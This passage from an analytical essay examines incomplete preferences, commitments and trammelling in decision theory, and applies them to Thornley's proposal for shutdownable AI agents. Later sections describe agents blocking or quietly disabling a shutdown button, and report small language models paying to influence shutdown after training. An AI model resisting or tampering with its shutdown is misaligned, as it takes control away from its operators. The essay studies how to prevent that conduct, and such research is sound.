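| Judges each offer on its own, tosses a coin | A 3/8, B 3/8, A+ 1/8, B+ 1/8 | 1/2 | 55.25 | 65.25 |
| Judges each offer on its own, prefers A+ to B and B to A | A+ 1/2, B 1/2 | 1/2 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| Looks ahead and takes the bonus | A+ 1/2, B+ 1/2 | 0 | 56 | 66 |

The completed agent still gets a dominated result half the time, as Thornley says. But it has the same chance of each career as the coin-tossing agent and gets a bonus twice as often, so it does better on both utility functions. The example is therefore consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's claim. It is also consistent with Thornley's larger point, because the agent that looks ahead does better still without completing its preferences.

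Commitments can also help short-sighted agents that have no gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent earning $60,000 as an accountant can move to a job paying $59,000, and from there to one paying $61,000. If it judges each offer on its own, it will refuse the first, so a designer who expected both offers would want to make it accept the first. This doesn't show that preferring more money is a mistake. Thornley thinks the pizza contract mainly shows that commitments are valuable to agents that won't look ahead later.

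He adds that a designer shouldn't always minimise the chance of a dominated result. Suppose the first move is to a post at $30,000, with only a 60% chance of going on to $61,000. Accepting leads to a dominated result 40% of the time and refusing 60%, but refusing is clearly better for an agent that cares about its average salary.

### Larger and less predictable worlds

Wentworth answers Thornley with his objection to small decision trees. A small tree leaves out most of the trades that might come up, which amounts to giving them zero probability, and completing one's preferences makes no difference when such trades have zero probability. He also points out that in Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its preferential gaps and completing its preferences, and never prefers to keep the gaps. He expects such indifference to be less common in a world with many more opportunities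 to trade.

The size of the tree isn't a problem in principle, because the proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* don't limit the number of choices or options. Petersen adds that if the agent is wrong about the tree, its mistakes come from its beliefs, not gaps in its preferences, since an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same kinds of situations.

Wentworth's case is stronger if we consider effort. An agent with a gap may have to compare a huge number of plans to be sure of avoiding a dominated one, and it has to remember what it planned or what it gave up. An agent that has completed its preferences can settle each offer with a single comparison, as long as its values already reflect what it might trade for later. This helps an agent with little memory or time. But choosing a good completion requires the same knowledge of likely offers as comparing plans does,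 and an agent that judges only the current offer can still miss improvements after completing its preferences, as in the B+ pump.

### Who does the binding?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent, rather than the agent itself, might complete the agent's preferences in advance. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to improve a score. This suggestion would explain how short-sighted trading can coexist with far-sighted contracting, but it also changes what the argument shows.

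In the traditional version of such arguments, as Thornley describes it, advanced agents would notice that their preferences lead them to dominated results and would therefore start to act like expected utility maximisers. He thinks the pizza contract doesn't support this prediction, because an agent able to notice the problem can also plan around it. But it does, in his view, support the claim that designers can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent's results by filling the gaps in its preferences, which he calls a "cool result in its own right".

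However, a designer's own preferences may favour leaving the gaps in the agent's preferences in place. Wentworth and Lorell wrote partly in response to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown, and they thought their argument counted against it. Thornley answers that people who want such an agent are themselves far-sighted designers, and can decide that keeping the gaps matters more to them than a few missed improvements in the agent's trades.

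Training is harder to control than deliberate design. Thornley accepts that gradient descent might make complete preferences hard to avoid, and in 2023 he was still trying to work out whether it would. The answer depends on what the training rewards. A process that only penalised missed improvements in trades would tend somewhat to fill gaps in the agent's preferences, since the completed agent in the table does better than the one that tosses coins. But the same process would reward looking ahead even more, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid those losses without having its gaps filled.

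## Must a precommitment be strictly preferred?

The pizza contract benefits two people, John and David. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth suggested how the result might carry over to a single agent. His idea was that if the subagents representing an agent's incomplete preferences would trade with each other until they acted like an agent with more complete preferences, the agent itself would precommit to act that way. He added that he had never worked through the maths.

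Petersen's proofs are meant to show that an agent using his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, couldn't predictably do better, by its own preferences, through some other sequence of actions. So he asked for an example in which the agent itself, not a group of bargaining subagents, strictly prefers being bound to following the rule. Wentworth didn't offer one, and the discussion moved on to what an observer could infer from the agent's choices.

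### Three standards

Petersen's demand is one of at least three standards for saying that an agent has reason to bind itself.

- *Strict preference*: the agent strictly prefers what it would get if bound to what it would get if unbound.
- *Improvement on some completions*: the bound result is better on at least one completion of the agent's preferences and worse on none.
- *Permission*: the agent does not strictly prefer what it would get if unbound.

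A contract meets the middle standard, which is the one subagents would apply, if it is better on at least one of the agent's utility functions and worse on none. If the set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences in the usual way, the agent strictly prefers any contract that meets this standard. The middle standard differs from strict preference only if strict preference requires a gain on every function.

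So it makes little difference whether we ask the agent or its subagents, as long as they all use the same probabilities. The other half of Petersen's demand, what the contract is compared with, matters more. John and David compare it with a situation where each keeps his veto, while Petersen compares it with what the agent would do under his rule. *Why Not Subagents* claims that binding makes the agent better off, but whether this is true depends on which of these is the alternative to the contract.

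### Bound and unbound results

Suppose the agent can bind itself, for free, to any course of action in the two career trees, including a randomised one. The table shows what each kind of agent gets without a commitment and which commitment, if any, it strictly prefers to that.

| Unbound agent | Souring tree: unbound result | Souring tree: preferred commitment | Sweetening tree: unbound result | Sweetening tree: preferred commitment |
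|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each offer | A 1/2, B 1/4, A− 1/4 | A 3/4, B 1/4 | A 1/2, B 1/4, A+ 1/4 | A+ 3/4, B 1/4 |
| Veto rule | A | None | A | A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | None | B or A+ | None |

In the souring tree, the coin-tossing agent's unbound result scores 57.25 on the first utility function and 62.25 on the second. If the agent binds itself to get A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, it scores 57.5 and 62.5. Binding leaves the chance of B unchanged and replaces the chance of A− with an equal chance of A, so the bound result stochastically dominates the unbound one. The gain is a quarter of a point, worth $250 a year in accountancy pay, so the agent would pay a small amount for this commitment.

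A more obvious commitment fails the test. The agent could toss its coin on Monday as before and, if it moves into music, sign the orchestra's contract so that it can't take A− on Tuesday. It would then get A or B with equal probability, which scores 55 on the first function, lower than before, and 65 on the second, higher than before. The contract replaces A− with B. The agent has a preferential gap between those two, so it doesn't strictly prefer to sign, even though signing rules out the dominated result. It also doesn't strictly prefer to promise never to leave accountancy, which scores 60 on both functions.

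To gain on both functions, the agent has to change Monday's choice as well as Tuesday's. It must exchange A for B about a quarter of the time and then always keep B. On these figures, any probability of keeping A between 0.725 and 0.775 is an improvement on both functions. Without the figures, only 3/4 is sure to be an improvement, because replacing A− with A is sure to be better, but replacing it with B is not.

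The agent with the veto rule keeps A in both trees. In the souring tree, no other result is better than A, but in the sweetening tree the agent could get A+ by binding itself to make both exchanges. It strictly prefers that commitment and would pay up to $1,000 a year for it. The pizza contract is a more complicated case of the same kind.

An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality already avoids A− in the first tree and A in the second. A commitment that changed how often it picks each of the remaining options would raise its score on one function and lower it on the other. The agent may accept a commitment only if doing so doesn't leave it with a worse outcome. If signing the orchestra's contract leaves the agent with B− instead of B, then the plan of moving into music and staying there without signing dominates the contract.

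This reasoning extends to any tree without chance nodes in which the agent settles on one plan. A commitment only removes options, so any result it could lead to was already available. Since the result of the agent's plan is maximal among the available results, the commitment can't lead to one the agent strictly prefers.

### Where the rule leaves something to gain

Elga's two bets on rain show why it matters that the agent settles on one plan. Whatever the chance of rain, accepting both bets is worth $5, while tossing a coin to decide on each bet has an expected value of $2.50. An agent that would otherwise toss coins therefore strictly prefers to bind itself to accept both.

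Now suppose the agent follows the spirit of Petersen's rule and never refuses both bets. If it refuses the dry bet, it accepts the rain bet. If it accepts the dry bet, it tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the rain bet. It then makes the rain bet alone half the time, the dry bet alone a quarter of the time, and both bets a quarter of the time. This policy is worth about $0.63 if the chance of rain is 10%, and exactly $5 if the chance is 80%.

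Binding itself to accept both bets would therefore help this agent at every probability in its range except the highest, where it would make no difference. The first two standards can give different results here. The commitment is better on some completions and worse on none, so on the usual definition the agent strictly prefers it. Someone who thinks strict preference requires a gain at every probability would disagree.

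The agent broke no rule, since each of the three combinations it might get is maximal. But a random choice among maximal options need not be as good as a compromise between them, which here is $5 for certain. The same can happen with precise probabilities and several utility functions. It doesn't happen in the career trees because each has only two undominated results, with no compromise between them. An agent that knows it picks at random can therefore meet Petersen's demand even if it follows his rule, although it could get the same benefit by deliberately picking the compromise.

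Chance nodes create a second exception. In Hare's case of the two envelopes, always taking the bonus scores higher on both functions, but a naive agent that looks inside before choosing may switch between permissible plans and so never take it. An agent that expects to switch strictly prefers to bind itself to taking the bonus and would pay to do so.

An agent can also strictly prefer to commit itself when its preferences have no gaps. In the variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a sophisticated agent with complete preferences would do far better if it could bind itself to leave the $1,000 behind whenever it sees the $1 million. A strict preference for being bound is evidence that the agent expects to choose badly later, whether because of gaps or for some other reason, or that others will respond to the commitment.

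### Does the rule already do what a contract would do?

One participant in the discussion with Petersen thought he had missed the point of the objection, which was that the only reason his agent couldn't be made better off was that it was already "colluding", as subagents do when they trade favours. On this view, colluding doesn't require actual subagents. An agent can notice that its preferences split into several complete orderings, and trade these off against each other to gain resources without doing worse by any of them.

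The participant's example was an artificial agent with a shutdown button and a preferential gap between outcomes where someone has pressed the button and outcomes where nobody has. Suppose the agent can go from an unpressed state through pressed states to a better unpressed state. If it refuses because the steps in between cross a gap, it passes up a sure gain. If it accepts, it acts just like a group of cooperating subagents.

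This is the single-sweetening tree with different labels, and a member of the veto committee would block the first step. The participant is right that Petersen's rule requires this step without any contract. Petersen's demand is also harder to meet than it first seems, because following the rule already achieves most of what a commitment could.

Petersen replied that the resemblance goes no further. Under his rule there are always some pairs of options, X and Y, between which the agent may choose either way. It might always take X, always take Y, or switch between them. He thinks this doesn't look like the outcome of a negotiation in which one subagent wants X, the other wants Y, and each gets a share of the picks.

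The two utility functions in the career example support him. Suppose a committee that needs both members' votes holds A, which each member scores at 60, and is negotiating over the sweetening tree. Let q be the probability that it takes A+ on Tuesday after moving into music. The first member's expected score is then 50 + 11q, so that member will agree to leave accountancy only if q is at least 10/11. Petersen's agent may move into music and stay there every time, which scores 50 on the first function instead of 60, so the committee would not agree to it.

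So the agent has to give up A, as the committee would, but it doesn't have to divide the gains as the committee would. The comparison with subagents explains why the agent has nothing left to buy, but overstates how much it has decided.

The objection does raise a practical question about how the agent manages to follow the rule. An agent needs no contract if it can rely on itself to decline A− on Tuesday. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the coin-tossing agent and may gain by binding itself.

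### Would the agent mind having its gaps filled?

Even if Petersen's agent has no strict preference for binding itself, the gaps in its preferences may not last. The agent might bind itself anyway because it has no preference against doing so.

Thornley takes this possibility seriously. Agents usually have a reason to preserve their strict preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y will refuse an offer to reverse that preference, because accepting would lead it to choose Y later, which is worse by its current preferences. Writers on artificial agents call this goal-content integrity. Thornley grants that an agent seems to have no such reason to preserve a preferential gap. If an agent with a gap between X and Y comes to prefer X, it will later choose X, which is not worse than Y by its current preferences. He adds that the risk is greater because filling gaps is one way to avoid dominated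 results, even if it isn't the only way.

An agent with no strict preference about whether to precommit may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap. Suppose an agent that follows Petersen's rule would pick between A and B with equal probability in the souring tree. That even pick scores 55 on one function and 65 on the other, while a commitment to A scores 60 on both. The agent therefore has a gap between binding itself and staying unbound, and a small payment for signing need not make it prefer to sign. The salary would have to rise by $5,000 before signing became mandatory. But if the agent was going to keep A anyway, it is indifferent to a free commitment to A, and even a $1 payment would make signing mandatory.

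Permission to fill a gap is also riskier if the agent gets many chances to do so. An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin each time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still having the gap after ten chances. Once it has filled the gap, it has a strict preference, which it does have a reason to preserve. So even if the agent never prefers filling its gaps to keeping them, the gaps may disappear over time and not come back.

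Thornley suggests that his proposal might prevent this. He wants artificial agents to have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. They would also follow a principle he calls Timestep Dominance. Roughly, an agent must prefer one option to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility whenever shutdown comes, and more for at least one shutdown time. Filling a gap in its preferences would probably use up resources, and it would not improve the agent's results for any given shutdown time, because the only gaps it could fill are between trajectories of different lengths. The agent would therefore strictly prefer to leave its gaps unfilled.

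The same reasoning forbids Petersen's agent to pay the orchestra's fee, and it works as long as filling gaps uses resources. But keeping gaps can use resources too. An agent with complete preferences may spend less effort comparing and remembering plans, as Wentworth's case for larger worlds suggests. If that saves more resources than filling the gaps uses, Timestep Dominance could favour filling them. The reasoning also doesn't prevent someone else, such as a developer who trains the agent further, from filling them.

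### Williamson's argument for keeping gaps

Tim L. Williamson, who commented on Thornley's proposal, has argued that agents with gaps in their preferences will often prefer to keep them, because turning a gap into a preference will also affect the agent's choices between other options, and some of those choices will look bad by its current preferences. Thornley has said that a quick version of the argument did not convince him, though he had not yet read the longer one.

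The argument clearly works against careless ways of filling a gap. Suppose the agent in the career example comes to prefer music to accountancy at $60,000 by raising music's score to 100 points, while still giving accountancy one point per $1,000. It will then choose music over accountancy at $80,000. Before the change, it strictly prefers accountancy at $80,000, which scores higher than music on both of the agent's functions. The agent therefore has good reason to refuse the change if it might later be offered accountancy at that salary.

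But the agent can fill its gaps more carefully by taking a weighted average of its two functions, with some weight on each. With equal weights, music gets 60 points. If the agent looks ahead and maximises this average, it will never choose a plan that it now disprefers to another available plan. Any plan it preferred would score at least as high on both functions and higher on one, so that plan would also have a higher average and the agent would have chosen it instead. This holds for lotteries as well as for outcomes that are certain, provided that the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities as they do with the transparent boxes. For an agent of this kind, Williamson's argument rules out only some ways of filling gaps.

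It works better for the agents Thornley has in mind. In a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, he describes an agent that can either leave its shutdown button alone or give something up to block it.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Probability 0.9, total utility 1 | Probability 0.1, total utility 3 |
| Block the button | Probability 0.1, total utility 0 | Probability 0.9, total utility 2 |

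Leaving the button alone gives one more unit of utility no matter when shutdown occurs, so Timestep Dominance requires the agent to prefer it. Thornley uses the example to argue that an agent's earlier choices will not lead it to resist shutdown. The example also supports Williamson. Suppose the agent fills the gaps in its preferences by caring about total utility, however long it runs. It would then expect 1.2 from leaving the button alone and 1.8 from blocking it, so it would block it. The agent currently strictly prefers to leave the button alone, so if it expects a choice like this one, it has a reason to refuse to fill the gaps this way, even if doing so is free.

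A different weighting would not solve this problem. To maximise expected utility, the agent would have to prefer some trajectories to others of a different length. It would then accept a small enough loss to make the preferred length more likely, which Timestep Dominance forbids. The agent therefore cannot become an expected utility maximiser and keep all its strict preferences, so in that sense those preferences have no completion.

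Whether an agent objects to having its gaps filled therefore depends on its preferences between lotteries. An agent willing to trade its utility functions off against each other has no general objection, but an agent that refuses on principle to give anything up to shift probability across a gap has a strong one. Thornley also suggests training agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he would not want to rely on this.

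### Preferring a smaller menu

Economists study commitment by asking how people rank menus, the sets of options they will later choose from. Someone who pays for a commitment is paying for a smaller menu. In the career example, an agent that moves into music on Monday faces the menu {B, A−} on Tuesday, and the orchestra's contract reduces that menu to {B}.

In David Kreps's 1979 model of preference for flexibility, nobody would sign. Under its key axiom, monotonicity, a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The model describes someone who doesn't yet know what they will want and values each menu by the best option it offers under each possible future taste. Suppose the agent's two utility functions are two equally likely future tastes. The menu {B} is then worth 60 points, the average of 50 and 70. The menu {B, A−} is worth 64.5, because the agent will take A− if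 it turns out to have the first taste. The agent therefore does better to keep the return to accountancy open.

This reasonably describes someone who expects to find out what they want, but not an agent with a stable gap. That agent will still have both functions on Tuesday and will be no better able to choose between B and A−, so the flexibility that seems useful on Monday may only lead to another arbitrary choice.

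Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation allows a preference for smaller menus. It replaces monotonicity with an axiom called set betweenness. Under this axiom, if one menu is at least as good as another, a menu that combines them is no better than the first and no worse than the second. Irene, the dieter who considered having her jaw wired shut, could strictly prefer a restaurant serving only salad to one that also serves cake. She might give in to the cake, and even if she resisted it, the effort would spoil her meal.

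Set betweenness has little bearing on the orchestra's contract, because it applies only when one of two menus is at least as good as the other, and the agent has a gap between {B} and {A−}. Irene knows when she plans that she would rather not eat the cake, whereas the agent has no such preference about returning to accountancy. Both models also assume that the person can rank every pair of menus, so neither was designed for gaps.

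A 2012 model by Eric Danan, Ani Guerdjikova and Alexander Zimper comes closer. It describes someone who is unsure of their tastes and expects to be just as unsure when they choose. This person dislikes choosing between options they can't rank, and ignores any option that is worse than another whatever their tastes turn out to be. They therefore favour menus with fewer undominated options. Adding A− to a menu that contains A makes no difference, since A− is worse on both utility functions. Adding A− to a menu that contains only B leaves them with two options they can't rank, so they may prefer the contract even if they would have kept B without it.

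Such a person could meet Petersen's demand, because they would strictly prefer being bound, but they would gain relief from indecision rather than a better career. If we follow Gustafsson and count everything a person cares about as part of the outcome, then "music after a miserable Tuesday" is a souring of B, which the contract avoids. They would have the same reason to fill the preference gap permanently. An agent that doesn't mind indecision has no such reason. Neither does an agent for whom Petersen's rule has already settled Tuesday's choice, unless lacking a preference bothers it even when it knows what to choose.

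## Does keeping to a plan complete the agent's preferences?

An agent that never fills the gaps in its preferences on purpose may still eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, if more and more of its choices become fixed. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this trammelling. In the single-souring tree, for example, an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and has given up accountancy (A) for music (B) reliably turns down slightly worse-paid accountancy (A−), just as an agent that preferred music would.

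### Fitting a utility function to the agent's choices

Nearly any single observed sequence of choices fits some utility function. A function that gives every option the same number fits any sequence, because an agent indifferent between all its options may choose any of them. For the souring tree, a less trivial function gives A and B 60 points each and A− 59. An agent with this function may keep A, or take B and stay in music, but it never takes A−. An observer who sees only this tree can't distinguish this agent from one that has a gap and follows Petersen's rule.

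It is much harder to find one utility function that fits what the agent would do with every menu. Petersen gives an example with two menus, in which A+ is accountancy with a small raise and B+ is a slightly better career in music.

| Menu | Agent with a gap between accountancy and music | Agent indifferent between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+ and B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B and B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ |

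Indifference between A+ and B fits the first menu. But an agent with that indifference who prefers B+ to B must also prefer B+ to A+. It would therefore always take B+ from the second menu, whereas the agent with a gap might take A+. No utility function fits both menus. The first menu requires A+ and B to have the same utility, and the second requires A+ and B+ to have the same utility, but B+ must have a higher utility than B.

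Someone who sees only one choice from each menu could easily miss this. Three of the four possible combinations fit a utility function that ranks B+ above B. The exception is taking B from the first menu and A+ from the second, which an agent that tosses a fair coin for each choice does a quarter of the time.

Repeated choices can mislead an observer too. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people asked which of two answers from a language model is better. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose at random and reverse the choice later. A system designed for complete preferences would then treat the person as less than fully rational.

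Wentworth suggests that a more revealing test is whether the agent will pay to switch. Suppose an agent refuses to pay $100 a year to move from accountancy at $59,000 to music, and also refuses to pay $100 a year to move from music to accountancy at $61,000. If it had complete preferences and cared about pay in the usual way, the first refusal would mean that music is worth at most $59,100 to it, and the second that music is worth at least $60,900. Both can't be true, so the two refusals reveal a gap in its preferences.

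Petersen also gives an example with successive choices, which we can adapt to an agent that picks a job for each of two years and doesn't care which job comes first. In the first year it chooses between A and B+, and in the second between A+ and B. It should not end up with A and B, because B+ and A+ would be better. Any of the other three pairs is permissible, including B+ and B. But if the agent were indifferent between A and B+, it would prefer A to B, and therefore A+ to B, so it would never take B in the second year.

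A participant in the discussion objected that if complete preferences can always explain an agent's choices afterwards, one might as well build an agent with complete preferences. The objection is partly right, because a utility function over whole pairs of jobs could give the three permissible pairs the same value and the fourth a lower one. Petersen's example rules this out only on the assumption that the value of a pair depends on the value of each job separately. However, this function may no longer match the agent's choices if one of the jobs improves slightly. An agent that was indifferent between the three pairs would then always choose a pair containing the improved job, while an agent with a preferential gap might still choose B+ and B.

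### When the agent knows the tree

Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur when the agent knows the structure of its decision tree, even if the tree contains chance nodes. This part of his case, written with Eric Chen, is a conceptual argument, not a proof. It relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent does.

Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and the two are five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay to water. Either choice was permissible when it set off. Similarly, an agent that has moved into music on Monday will predictably decline A− on Tuesday. A− was never a permissible result to aim for, since A was available and better, so declining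 it on Tuesday doesn't remove anything from the set of permissible results.

Petersen argues that giving the agent a new tree after it finishes the old one may not teach us anything, because the new tree is just a continuation of the old one. If the agent allowed for a new tree, its original plan already covered what to do in it.

### When the tree grows

This argument doesn't apply to an agent that never considered a later choice. Petersen studies agents that treat some point as the end of the tree and discover on arrival that they have another choice. This differs from a chance node because the agent gave the further choice no probability. His formal results for these cases cover only trees without chance nodes.

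Suppose first that the tree grows without adding new options. On Monday the agent thinks it is making a final choice between A and B. It takes B and then learns that it can still go back to A. Both remain permissible. Petersen proves (Proposition 7) that choice stays arbitrary in cases like this, where the set of available options is fixed. The proof relies on the fact that an option permissible in a larger set is still permissible in a smaller one, so the option the agent was heading for, which remains available, also remains permissible.

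New options can change this. If the agent takes B on Monday and then learns of an unexpected chance to exchange it for A−, it has a preferential gap between the two. But it knows that it could have had A, which is better than A−. Petersen extends his rule to such cases, so that the agent never picks something if it knew it could have had something better. The agent must therefore keep B. A− was not part of the original choice, so we can't say that the agent had already ruled it out. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

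His Proposition 8 limits how far this can go. Unlike his earlier propositions, it assumes transitive preferences. It states that if the agent can't compare certain options with each other and strictly prefers nothing else to any of them, choice between them remains arbitrary however the tree grows. The extended rule can't exclude any of these options, because it excludes an option only when the agent could have had something better.

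Proposition 9 gives a minimum number of such options. Suppose all the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The best option in each class satisfies the conditions of Proposition 8. So if there are n classes, choice is sure to stay arbitrary between at least n options.

With three accountancy jobs (A−, A and A+) and three careers in music (B−, B and B+), the agent's history may require it to take B over A−, or A over B−. But its history can never require it to take A+ over B+, or B+ over A+.

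This sorting is not always possible. The agent in the career example can't compare music with accountancy at $60,000, but it prefers accountancy at $80,000 to both. If we add the $80,000 job to the list, the options no longer fall into separate classes, because the agent strictly prefers that job to all the others. The proposition therefore applies better to agents whose gaps remain however much one option improves than to most people, whose gaps usually close when the difference is large enough.

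| Decision tree | Can past choices settle a choice across a gap? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Structure known, with or without chance nodes | No, beyond what the initial plan settled | Conceptual argument |
| Grows without new options, no chance nodes | No | Proposition 7 |
| Grows with new options, no chance nodes | Sometimes, but not between the best options in each class | Propositions 8 and 9 |
| Grows and contains chance nodes | Petersen expects similar results | Not proved |

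The formal results also give the conceptual argument some support. Petersen points out that wherever choice stays arbitrary in a growing tree under the extended rule, it also stays arbitrary in a known tree under the original rule. So a reader who rejects the argument about the mule can still accept that, in known trees without chance nodes, the best accountancy job and the best career in music both remain open.

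### Does the completion happen at the start?

Wentworth was not persuaded by the argument for known trees. He argues that Petersen's proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the outset and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thinks this is trammelling even though nobody knew beforehand which plan the agent would pick. If an agent's preferences gradually became complete, we would still call that trammelling even if we couldn't predict the final ordering.

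The two menus from earlier support his point. Suppose the agent knows that a fair coin will determine which menu it gets. The combination that revealed its gap was B from the first menu and A+ from the second. As a plan, this scores 55.5 on the first utility function and 65.5 on the second. Taking A+ from the first menu and B+ from the second scores 56 and 66, so the revealing plan is dominated and Petersen's rule forbids it. Every plan the rule permits fits some utility function. With a biased coin, there may be no single plan that beats the revealing plan, but some random mixture of the other plans still would.

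When an agent foresees all of its choices and settles on one undominated plan, a single utility function can describe what it does in that decision tree. An agent that reconsiders after the toss keeps more freedom but, as in Hare's case of the two envelopes, may then choose in a way that misses the bonus however the toss comes out.

Petersen replies that the agent still has incomplete preferences when it picks its plan. Taking B from a menu of A, A+ and B doesn't show that the agent prefers B to A+, and it might take A+ if it faced the menu again. He uses "trammelling" to mean the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice, which hasn't happened here.

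This is a good answer to the claim that the agent's preferences have changed, because a plan that fits a utility function doesn't commit the agent to using the same function in another decision tree, or after someone improves one of the options. It is weaker for someone who has to deal with the agent after it has chosen its plan. Wentworth was thinking of an artificial agent with a shutdown button. If such an agent settled at the start on a plan that left the button unpressed, it might stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans isn't enough to prevent this, and says the agent must also meet the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

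In the later discussion, Wentworth restated his question in terms of behaviour. He asked whether agents using Petersen's rule can keep turning down costly opportunities to switch across a gap, without artificial limits on their abilities or the richness of their environment. Petersen thought his results were grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out formally how his rule would combine with Thornley's conditions.

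### Crossing a gap to reach something better

A far-sighted agent may also have to trade across a preferential gap to get what it wants. In the single-sweetening tree, Petersen's rule requires it to give up A for B on Monday so that it can reach A+ later. One participant in the discussion thought this undermined the reason for giving artificial agents incomplete preferences. The hope was that such an agent would try to improve its situation only among outcomes of the kind it already had. If nobody presses the button in A and A+ but somebody does in B, the agent now has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

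Petersen replied that his rule lets the agent end up with either A+ or B. Since the rule requires neither, the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The participant answered that Monday's choice is still forced. The agent might also break ties in favour of the kind of outcome it started with. It would then always go from A through B to A+, but would stay with B if it started there. An agent that began with its button unpressed would take whatever steps led to the best unpressed future, including steps to prevent a press.

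Petersen's rule limits which outcomes the agent may reach, but the agent can still choose among those outcomes in a way that always favours an unpressed button. To prevent that, the agent needs either a different way of breaking ties or a strict preference against interfering.

### Agents that do not mind when they are shut down

Thornley wants to design artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves, roughly, that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press accordingly. A second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Making an agent indifferent wouldn't reliably avoid this, because a slight improvement to the future in which it keeps running would make it prefer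 that future.

This is why he wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer to make more money for its user in a given number of steps, but no amount of money would make it prefer a long trajectory to a short one. If past choices turned this lack of preference into a preference for the long trajectory, the agent could acquire a reason to resist shutdown.

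Petersen's bound suits this proposal well. If the agent can compare any two trajectories of the same length, each length forms its own class. With ten possible lengths, the agent can still choose the best trajectory of each length, however many new options it discovers. But the bound doesn't preserve every preferential gap. The agent might still have to choose a good long trajectory over a mediocre short one because it had earlier given up a better short one.

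Thornley's main protection against this is a strict preference. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (last revised July 2026), he proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, lead the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. In the earlier shutdown-button example, the agent would ignore that blocking the button makes late shutdown more likely. Whatever weights it gives to early and late shutdown, it uses the same weights for both options. Leaving the button alone is better by one unit of utility whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent leaves it alone.

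Thornley has argued that trammelling can't reverse this, because it only turns gaps into preferences and never overturns a preference the agent already has. The argument works well when the agent has to give up something it cares about to resist shutdown, but it is less secure otherwise. For example, an agent might use idle computing time to disable the button without giving up anything it cares about at any trajectory length.

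Thornley's training method creates the gaps by lowering an agent's reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing between lengths at random, which is what Thornley means by lacking a preference between them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) tests the method on simple agents that move around a grid. The agents learned to choose randomly between lengths and to pursue their goals effectively within each length.

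In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more general reinforcement learning agents and to language models. The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are small by current standards. Cullen and colleagues also tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

| Measure | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
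|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

This is close to Wentworth's test of whether an agent will give something up to cross a gap. The training had a large effect, but a model that 30% of the time gives something up to influence shutdown is still far from one that never does. The figures measure responses to individual prompts, so we can't infer from them whether a gap would survive a long series of connected choices.

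Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, has almost the opposite worry, that the gaps will persist and make the agents less useful. He considers a grid where agents collect coins and can press a button to prolong the game. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button if this lets it collect more coins, whereas an agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the short and long games. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game ten. A neutral agent that plays each half the time collects 5.5 coins on average, compared with 10 for an agent that always plays the long game. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins.

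The usefulness measure in these experiments omits this loss because it compares an agent's performance only with the best possible for the length of game it ends up playing. Both agents in the example get a perfect score. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this, but questions whether the danger of shutdown resistance is great enough to justify the loss. The loss is partly deliberate, since an agent that prolonged its own operation whenever this was beneficial would be the kind of agent Thornley wants to avoid. Still, a high usefulness score doesn't show that the loss from neutrality is small.

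Benavoli and colleagues look for a solution that doesn't depend on preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths. The incomplete preferences they allow for belong to the human whom the artificial agent is helping. They give the human's instruction about shutdown lexical priority, so if the human asks the agent to shut down, evading shutdown is impermissible however much the agent could achieve by continuing. Trammelling does not threaten this part of their proposal, because the agent strictly prefers to obey the instruction, which leaves no gap for later choices to fill.
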